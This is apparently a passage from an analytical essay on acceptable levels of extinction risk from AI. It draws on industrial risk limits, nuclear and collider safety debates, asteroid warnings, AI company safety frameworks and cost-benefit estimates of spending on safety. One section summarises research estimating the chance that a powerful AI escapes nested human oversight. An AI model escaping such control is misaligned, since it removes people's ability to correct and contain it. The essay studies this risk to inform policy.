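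### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

Nothing in the formulas prevents anyone from setting N to the population of the world. With eight billion deaths, the British line gives

F = 0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10^−12,

or about 1.25 in a trillion a year. The Dutch line gives

F = 0.001 / (8,000,000,000)^2 ≈ 1.6 × 10^−23.

The British line would allow one human extinction about every 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. A one-percent chance of extinction by 2100 works out to a yearly risk about 100 million times this limit. Even the superforecasters' median estimate for the years up to 2030, about 1 in 8 million a year, is 100,000 times the limit.

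These results are only illustrations, because the lines were never meant for so many deaths. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it can hardly be used to decide whether a risk of extinction is acceptable. Eight billion deaths is also 160 million times the 50 in HSE's criterion, and when the lines are extended that far, the result depends heavily on the slope chosen. The Dutch line is 100 times stricter than the British one for 10 deaths and 80 billion times stricter for eight billion.

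The natural risk from asteroids would also exceed the extended British limit. An asteroid as large as the one that struck Earth 66 million years ago arrives roughly once in 100 million years. If such an impact would kill everyone, the risk would be 8,000 times the limit, yet nobody concludes from it that life on Earth is intolerably dangerous.

The general result, however, holds even if the limit tightens much more slowly as deaths rise. Suppose the tolerable frequency falls only with the square root of the number of deaths, so that an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be ten times rarer. Starting from HSE's limit for 50 deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 63 million a year, and a one-percent chance by 2100 would still be about 8,600 times that. To bring one percent within the limit, someone would have to deny that an accident that kills everyone should be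 much rarer than one that kills 50 people.

HSE also believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because the consequences are too extreme. No one could apply this literally, because it would rule out any activity with the slightest chance of causing extinction. But ONR's 2026 draft has a workable version for nuclear accidents. Operators should show that they have "practically eliminated" large releases of radioactive material, either by making them physically impossible or by giving strong evidence that they are extremely unlikely.

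British regulators may ban an activity when its risks are high and they cannot find controls they trust. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. Such bans are rare because most industrial risks can be controlled. Anthropic's head of alignment science has admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Under this test, that would count against developing it, whatever the exact probability of extinction.

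Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the aviation and British nuclear limits as examples of risk thresholds, which are stated limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. They recommend that AI companies define such thresholds too, but not base decisions on them alone while estimates of AI risk remain so unreliable. For now, they think companies should rely mainly on tests of what an AI system can do.

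### One percent and an asteroid

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has more than a one-percent chance of hitting Earth. An asteroid that small might do little harm. One nearly 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, but killed nobody.

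In December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid, 2024 YR4, whose path would bring it close to Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning on 29 January 2025, after the chance of an impact passed one percent. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. Within a week it had fallen to a few thousandths of a percent, and astronomers soon ruled out an impact in 2032.

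The calculated chance of an impact rose and then fell because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid could be, not because anyone had made a mistake. Early observations showed only that it would be somewhere within a long, narrow region on the day of its approach, and Earth took up a small part of that region. As the region shrank, Earth took up a larger share of it, so the chance rose. Once the region had shrunk enough to exclude Earth, the chance fell sharply.

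The warning prompted observatories around the world to track the asteroid, and astronomers got time on the James Webb Space Telescope to measure it. A second international group, which advises on missions to deflect asteroids, is supposed to start considering its options at the same one-percent level if an object is more than 50 metres across and could hit within 50 years.

If a one-percent chance of losing a city nearly eight years away deserves an international warning, a one-percent chance of losing everyone surely deserves at least as much attention. But the asteroid threshold triggers only a warning and more research, which cost little. It does not define a tolerable level of risk, and nobody had to give up a valuable technology to keep watching 2024 YR4. Astronomers could also expect a few more weeks of observation to give them a nearly certain answer, which nobody can expect for AI.

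### Would you board the plane?

People who worry about AI often compare it to an unsafe aircraft. In *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, the campaign group PauseAI asks readers whether they would join a test flight of a new plane if its engineers thought it had a 14 percent chance of crashing. PauseAI takes the figure from AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", which covers more than extinction.

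Air travel offers a familiar safety standard for judging a one-percent risk. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day worldwide, so if one in a hundred crashed, there would be about 1,000 crashes a day. No regulator would let an aircraft with that crash rate carry passengers, and few people would board one for a holiday. The comparison also rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, since a manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers.

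A flight lasts a few hours, though, while a one-percent chance of extinction by 2100 covers 74 years. Someone who flew once a week, with a one-percent chance of crashing each time, would probably be dead within two years. People may refuse such a flight because they know that routinely taking this much risk would soon kill them, and that reason is weaker for a risk that humanity runs only once. The comparison fits better if most of the danger would come in a short period after superintelligence arrives.

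Passengers can also usually take another plane or stay at home, and all they lose is a trip. Someone who needed an urgent operation abroad might sensibly board a plane with a one-percent chance of crashing. Seriously ill patients accept treatments with at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe when their illness is more likely to kill them, although Axios suggests that very few people would accept such odds from an aircraft, a medicine or a nuclear power station. Whether AI is more like an ordinary trip or the urgent operation depends on what people would lose by delaying it or doing without it.

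In other ways, the comparison with air travel is too favorable to AI. A passenger can refuse to board a plane, but most people cannot opt out of the risk from superintelligence. Test pilots volunteer to fly new aircraft before passengers do, and if they crash, engineers can study the wreckage and change the design. Developers can test weaker AI systems in a similar way, but if a superintelligence caused human extinction when it was first used, it would kill people who had never volunteered and leave no one to correct the design.

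## Has anyone set an acceptable chance of human extinction?

No regulator appears to have set a limit on the chance of human extinction, and F-N lines were never meant to supply one. A few scientists have named their own figures for nuclear weapons, particle colliders and AI.

### Three in a million

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to work on the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air hot enough to fuse, releasing energy that might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided to continue while trying to work out the risk, because German scientists might be building a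 bomb too.

The writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton about this for the *American Weekly* in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the main passages. Compton told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But Buck also reported that Compton would have stopped the project only if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

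Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected this account. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled doing the calculation himself in 1942 and finding the reaction incredibly unlikely. Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this, but Compton never saw the work. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues gave a fuller analysis and found that burning air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. When a professor repeated Buck's number in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible" and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

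The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent is less sure that Buck got it wrong. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that Compton apparently never corrected the article, although it made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life. Kent infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported. But the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

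At best, the figure shows what one senior scientist thought tolerable in a race against Nazi Germany, which had surrendered before the first test in July 1945. Accounts of the figure also differ. Horgan gives it as one in three million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on controlling AI, gives it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher. By Buck's version, a one-percent chance of extinction is more than 3,000 times the risk Compton would have accepted.

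### The collider and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some members of the public feared that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this in print, but mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new kind of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert the ordinary matter around it into the same kind and grow until it had consumed the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", and that the press covered it anyway. The laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

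The four physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form. They also had evidence from the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years in collisions much like those planned at RHIC. If such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. The physicists used its survival to derive upper limits on the chance of disaster during RHIC's planned ten years, ranging from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were. A second group used the rate at which stars explode to derive an upper limit of 1 in 50 million, which it called "safe and stringent".

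Kent multiplied that limit by the number of people then alive:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

The four physicists' most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000 expected deaths when multiplied by the world's population. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number, because people normally prefer a sure loss to a gamble with the same average loss and a ruinous worst case. Alvaro de Rujula, who belonged to the second group and led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called the multiplication "absurd".

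The 120 deaths are an upper limit, not a forecast. Kent accepted that the true risk was zero if current physics was right. But he thought an upper limit is reassuring on its own only if people would still go ahead knowing the risk was exactly that high.

Both groups had misjudged how reassuring their numbers were. The second group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were at the group's limit, a run that long would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The four physicists wrote in their first draft that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent objected. In the revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues decline to decide what risk would be acceptable and rest their case on the physics. Kent understood that the US government had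 authorised the collider partly on the strength of the first draft, and knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get new approval.

### One in a quadrillion

Kent also worked out how small the risk would have to be to match existing policy. Britain's radiation protection board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million a year. Kent assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people. If the tolerable risk falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone is

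0.000001 × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^−15 a year,

or about one in a quadrillion. Kent thought that an acceptable risk should be well below even this.

Kent then counted future generations. If ten billion people were alive at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasted another billion years, extinction now would prevent 10^17 lives. That is ten million times the number of people alive at once, so the limit would fall to 10^−22 a year. He conceded that this step was controversial, since it is unclear who is harmed when people never come to exist.

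These limits depend heavily on where the calculation starts. Applying the same rule of proportion to the Health and Safety Executive's limit for accidents that kill 50 people gave a limit of 1.25 in a trillion a year, more than 1,000 times looser than Kent's, though both calculations start from British safety policy.

Kent's critics complained that he had ignored the benefits of research. He partly agreed, but replied that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. Others thought such limits would halt progress. Kent answered that nobody had tried very hard to meet them. Brookhaven, for example, could have commissioned more theoretical work and started with cautious experiments.

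Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put this natural risk at roughly one in a billion a year. He knew thoughtful people who found the test reasonable, but he disagreed. He argued that an industry killing 10,000 people a year without their consent could hardly excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

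There is also a practical problem with very strict limits, which is that nobody may be able to show that an activity meets them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

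Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. If the chance of disaster given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, then the chance that the report is flawed and disaster happens is one in a million, a thousand times the risk in the report.

This matters for colliders because physicists have given extremely low probabilities of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Even if that calculation is right, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the safety assessment. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about one in a trillion to meet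 Kent's limit. Independent safety arguments help because all of them would have to fail at once.

### Figures proposed for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has suggested a limit on the risk from AI that resembles the asteroid test. He gave evidence on 2 December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk people would accept "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year", which is about how often asteroids large enough to threaten extinction hit Earth. He wanted confidence that the risk from AI was no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards.

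Russell offered this as a judgement about what humanity would find reasonable and cited no survey. Kent's objection to the asteroid test applies to it too. The limit is lenient by the standards of the collider debate, ten million times higher than Kent's, yet current estimates far exceed it. Even the superforecasters' 2022 median for the years up to 2030, about 1 in 8 million a year, is 12 times the limit.

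| Proposed or reported limit | Size | One percent by 2100 is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Buck reported it | 3 in 1 million for one bomb project | 3,300 |
| Russell, for AI | 1 in 100 million a year | 14,000 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in 1 billion a year | 140,000 |
| Kent, counting people alive now | 1 in 10^15 a year | 140 billion |
| Kent, counting future generations | 1 in 10^22 a year | 1.4 × 10^18 |

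*The comparison with Compton uses the whole one percent. The others spread it evenly over 74 years.*

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant" before they build superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper he co-wrote, defines it as the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. The paper estimates this probability for a scheme in which people use a trusted AI to supervise a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. The estimate depends on how often each overseer would beat the system it supervises.

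The authors add that controlling one system would not be enough, because developers will face the same risk again with later systems. If each new system independently had a one-percent chance of escaping, people would have only about even odds of still being in control after 69 of them.

PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark calculated a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. Tegmark told companies that it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hopes that if several companies agree on a method and publish their results, there will be political pressure to act. His proposal doesn't set a maximum acceptable Compton constant, and the constant measures the chance of losing control of AI, which people might survive.

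### What AI companies limit instead

AI companies accept some level of risk whenever they train or release a powerful system, but most of their rules concern what the system can do. Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds, which limit harm directly, with compute thresholds and capability thresholds. A compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training, and the European Union's AI Act uses one to decide which models need extra scrutiny. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon.

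Companies can test an AI system's capabilities, but to estimate its risk they also have to guess who will misuse it, how well safeguards will work and whether it will behave as intended. A fixed risk limit would also give a company a reason to produce low estimates. And because people use the same system for many good and bad purposes, anyone setting a limit has to make difficult moral trade-offs between those uses.

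Koessler and colleagues nevertheless see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that commits to a number in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. It can compare different dangers on one scale and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. It can also replace its safety measures with better ones, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

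They therefore recommend using a risk threshold to choose the capability thresholds. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its AI enables a mass-casualty attack. Its analysts trace the steps such an attack would need and estimate that a model able to help with the hardest step would raise the chance to 1 in 10,000. The company would then test each model for that ability. If a model had it, the company would release the model only with safeguards that stop nine in ten attacks. These numbers are invented, but American nuclear regulators use risk goals in a similar way when they decide what safety measures a reactor needs.

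In practice, companies have mostly skipped the first step. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and the agreement let them define those thresholds by AI capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve safety frameworks that companies published afterwards against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

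None of the twelve companies stated what probability of a disaster of a given size would be acceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it. xAI set a threshold for deliberate misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set none for loss of control. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that an AI pursues the wrong goals. The frameworks are therefore vaguest about loss of control and misaligned goals, the dangers most closely linked to extinction.

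Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, and a company may be more or less careful in private than on paper. Some of the frameworks have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, still describes the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. One example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which is too vague to enforce consistently.

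Many companies also judge a system by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger that already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for using inconsistent baselines. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them consider competitors' conduct. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous system without them, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If ten companies each added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, each could call its contribution small, even though together they would add one percentage point.

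### Have AI companies weakened older limits?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the AI industry is abandoning standards that have worked since the Cold War. They focus mainly on military uses of AI. They say companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case", which they use without their original meaning, and have made competition with China an excuse for speed. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to build the Hiroshima bomb and later pioneered risk analysis. Even during an arms race, Starr recommended that nuclear power expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year.

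Khlaaf and West regard existential risk from AI as speculative and see talk of it as one excuse for lower standards. A reader can accept their complaint about standards without sharing that view. If the danger is real, a company that cites it has even more reason to meet the limits that apply to reactors.

The frameworks offer some support for the charge that companies have weakened their limits. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 omitted. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. But there was never an established limit on the chance of human extinction for companies to weaken.

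Lawmakers have not set an acceptable probability of extinction either. The EU's AI Act requires companies to manage the most serious risks in proportion to their severity and probability. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Under the Californian law, a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, so a company with vaguer rules has fewer ways to violate them.

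### Who could set a limit for everyone?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as the bridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a one-percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse, and a decent driver would at least ask. AI companies have not asked the public, and in Stelling and colleagues' review, nearly every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

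The collider reviews had a similar weakness. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how Brookhaven's director chose the physicists who would judge whether Brookhaven's own machine was safe. Kent objected to letting whichever scientists a laboratory consults set the acceptable risk by their personal standards. A physicist who understands strangelets can judge how likely a disaster is, but has no special insight into how much risk other people should bear. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr held a similar view of engineers. He thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether to accept it.

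Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI. Russell wants governments to step in. In Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, he accuses technology executives of playing Russian roulette. In AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he says the heads of the biggest companies understand the danger and calls for collective action to slow the race.

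A national government has a better claim than a company to set an acceptable risk, but it answers only to its own citizens. If American regulators accepted a one-percent chance of extinction, they would also be accepting it for future generations and about eight billion people who cannot vote in the United States. Requiring every person's consent would not work either, because somebody would always refuse, and almost any new technology would be forbidden. An agreement among many governments would come closest to representing everyone at risk. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU declared that they would identify thresholds for severe AI risks, but they have not agreed on a figure for extinction.

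Kent advised settling the acceptable risk well before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the outcome. Settling it that early is hard for superintelligence, because companies are already building towards it. He also thought policy should be based on the majority's view, which nobody has yet measured. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what chance of extinction would make prevention the top priority, but not what chance they would accept in exchange for a new technology.

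## How large is the expected loss at one percent?

Regulators mostly ask how likely a disaster can be before someone has to prevent it, while economists more often ask how much harm to expect on average and how much people should pay to reduce it.

### Eighty million deaths

The world has about eight billion people, so at a one-percent chance of extinction the expected loss is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths.

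A one percent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive is an expected loss of about 80 million lives. Covid-19 killed less than a tenth as many, a little over seven million by official counts. The 80 million is an average rather than a predicted death toll, since there is a 99 percent chance that humanity avoids extinction and a one percent chance that everyone dies.

Even a small reduction in the probability of extinction would save many lives on average. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematics research for AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, sets out Tsimerman's case for recruiting other mathematicians. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent (meaning 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 1 percent to 0.9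 percent), the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. Reducing a one-percent risk by a thousandth, to 0.999 percent, would save about 80,000 lives on average. Gowers, who agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute, says he is far too uncertain to defend a particular view of how large the risk is.

A count of deaths leaves out how much life each person would lose. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, written when the world had 7.6 billion people, estimates that the average person would lose 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow. A one-percent chance of that is an expected loss of about four months per person. If the risk is instead spread evenly over a century, the expected loss for someone with 32.5 years left is only about 19 days, because they will probably die of something else first. Many of the 80 million expected deaths would then be among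 people not yet born.

### The price of a one-percent risk

Governments weigh deaths against money using the value of a statistical life, the sum they will spend to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe how researchers estimate it. Some ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying this year, often about 1 in 10,000. Others infer it from what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, or from the extra wages for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the value American agencies use.

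The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this value to AI. As Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates, avoiding a one-percent risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person. The United States produces about $85,000 per person a year, so the whole country should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove the risk entirely. The payment would protect decades of remaining life, and people could spread it over many years. Jones suggests 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the danger comes within the next 10 to 20 years.

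Jones compares this with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output as they stayed at home and businesses closed. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount, but the response shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to avoid a risk smaller than one percent.

A value based on risks of 1 in 10,000 may not hold for a risk a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may be unable to find $100,000 to avoid the larger one, and giving up each extra dollar hurts more than the last. But no government can remove the whole risk at once. A policy that lowers it from 1 percent to 0.9 percent changes each person's risk by 1 in 1,000, much closer to the risks researchers have studied. If the policy costs only a small share of income, the difficulty of paying hardly matters.

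### How much does Jones recommend spending?

Removing the risk may be worth $100,000 per person, but how much to spend depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, people pay for safety work over ten years and then face the extinction risk once, at the end. If they spend a total of Y years' worth of national output, the remaining risk is

risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^Y.

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's output would eliminate. In the main case, Jones sets δ at 1 percent and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending an entire year's output would then reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5 percent.

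In this case, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, optimal spending falls to 5.9 percent. Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including starting risks between zero and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations.

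But the main result is hard to reconcile with the $100,000 calculation. A person who earns $85,000 and gives up 15.8 percent of it for ten years pays about $134,000. That is more than the $100,000 Jones thinks removing the whole risk is worth, and it removes only a third of the risk. At $10 million per statistical life, a reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000.

The mismatch seems to come from how the March 2025 working paper counts years. Ten years of spending reduce the risk, but the equation that weighs costs against benefits appears to include only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten, no spending would be justified in the main case, because the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending 1 percent of output would also be justified in fewer of the simulations.

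The value that Jones puts on avoiding a one-percent risk does not depend on this part of the model. But the model assumes that spending a whole year of the country's output would remove only a quarter of the danger. Spending that much is worthwhile only if it removes much more of it.

### A cheaper programme

Shulman and Thornley assume that it does, at least for the first few hundred billion dollars. They consider catastrophes caused by AI, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that would kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a one-percent chance of dying in one of these in the next decade. This one percent covers three dangers and a much shorter period than the years to 2100.

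In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a ten-year programme that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go on pandemic measures such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go on AI safety research and governance. They think the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

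They work out the benefit in four steps:

1. Five billion deaths among at most nine billion people means that each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7 percent of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

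The programme passes the cost-benefit test even with Shulman and Thornley's cautious numbers. With the values they consider more reasonable, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80 percent of the years of life saved.

The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know about our own, and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may be a low bar, as they say, but it is a judgement without data. Under the assumptions of Jones's main case, $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same money to reduce risk by more than 20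 times as much, though they spread it over three dangers. The two papers use similar values for a life, so nearly all the difference in their results comes from their assumptions about how well spending works.

Actual spending on AI safety is far smaller than either paper recommends. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, but they rely on Ord's estimate for 2020. In January 2026 Jones was still saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", according to Gilson (2026) at Stanford's business school. One percent of American output is more than $310 billion a year. Even if spending had grown a hundredfold since Ord's estimate, to as much as $10 billion, it would be about a thirtieth of that.

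Low spending does not show that people put a low value on their lives. Shulman and Thornley point out that almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but that anyone who works for it bears much of the cost and gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. Ord and other longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, stress that there could be trillions of them. If extinction prevented one trillion future lives, the expected loss from a one-percent chance would be ten billion lives, 125 times the expected loss of 80 million among people alive today.

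Matheny (2007) argues in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* that preventing even a very unlikely extinction could be worthwhile because it protects all future lives. The Lifeboat Foundation reports his estimate for one example, protection against asteroids, which would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved. That is very cheap, but Shulman and Thornley object to presenting such a figure to governments as an ordinary bargain. Officials set their spending limits for medicine and road safety with living people in mind. If they counted trillions of future people and funded everything that then looked cheap, the cost would soon be more than voters would accept.

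RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) shows how large the figures in a longtermist calculation can get. If every present and future life is worth just $50,000, human extinction would cost $150 quintillion. The journalist Bryan Walsh estimates that this would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike, more than nine times the world's annual output.

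Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that followed it might build underground colonies to restart civilisation, pay scientists not to develop risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Many people also reject the argument's premise because they do not think it is a great moral loss if someone never comes to exist.

A government has good reason to act even if it ignores the argument about future generations. The 80 million expected deaths do not include people whom extinction would prevent from being born, and the benefits to living Americans alone justify the cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme. Matheny reached a similar result for asteroids, calculating that spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year would be justified even if humanity had only one more generation to live.

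Shulman and Thornley also expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to remove nearly as much extinction risk as a longtermist one, because the cheapest measures account for most of the reduction. Suppose safer laboratories would halve the chance of a dangerous outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak kills everyone. If the extinction risk from outbreaks starts at 1 percent, whichever measure comes first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes only 0.25. The main exceptions are measures such as refuges, which would save few living people but might let a handful of survivors rebuild.

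### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Critics of expected value complain more generally that very large stakes can make almost any probability seem important. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a one-percent chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average, so expected value favours it. A third charity with a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000 people does equally well. If the number of people keeps growing as the chance shrinks, donors who follow expected value will eventually give up a certain good for a prospect that will almost surely come to nothing. Philosophers call this willingness to chase tiny probabilities fanaticism.

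For extinction, the problem of fanaticism arises mainly when future people count. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing all eight billion people alive today has an expected loss of 0.008 deaths, which nobody would spend much to prevent. If extinction would also prevent 10^17 future lives, the figure Adrian Kent used in his collider calculations, the same chance has an expected loss of about 100,000 lives. Someone who worries about fanaticism can leave future people out and still calculate 80 million expected deaths from a one-percent chance of extinction.

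### Is one percent small enough to ignore?

Some philosophers would avoid fanaticism by treating very small probabilities as zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 as an answer to a puzzle about gambling. In this puzzle, the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 crown for heads on the first toss, 2 crowns if it takes two tosses, 4 if it takes three, and so on. The expected prize is

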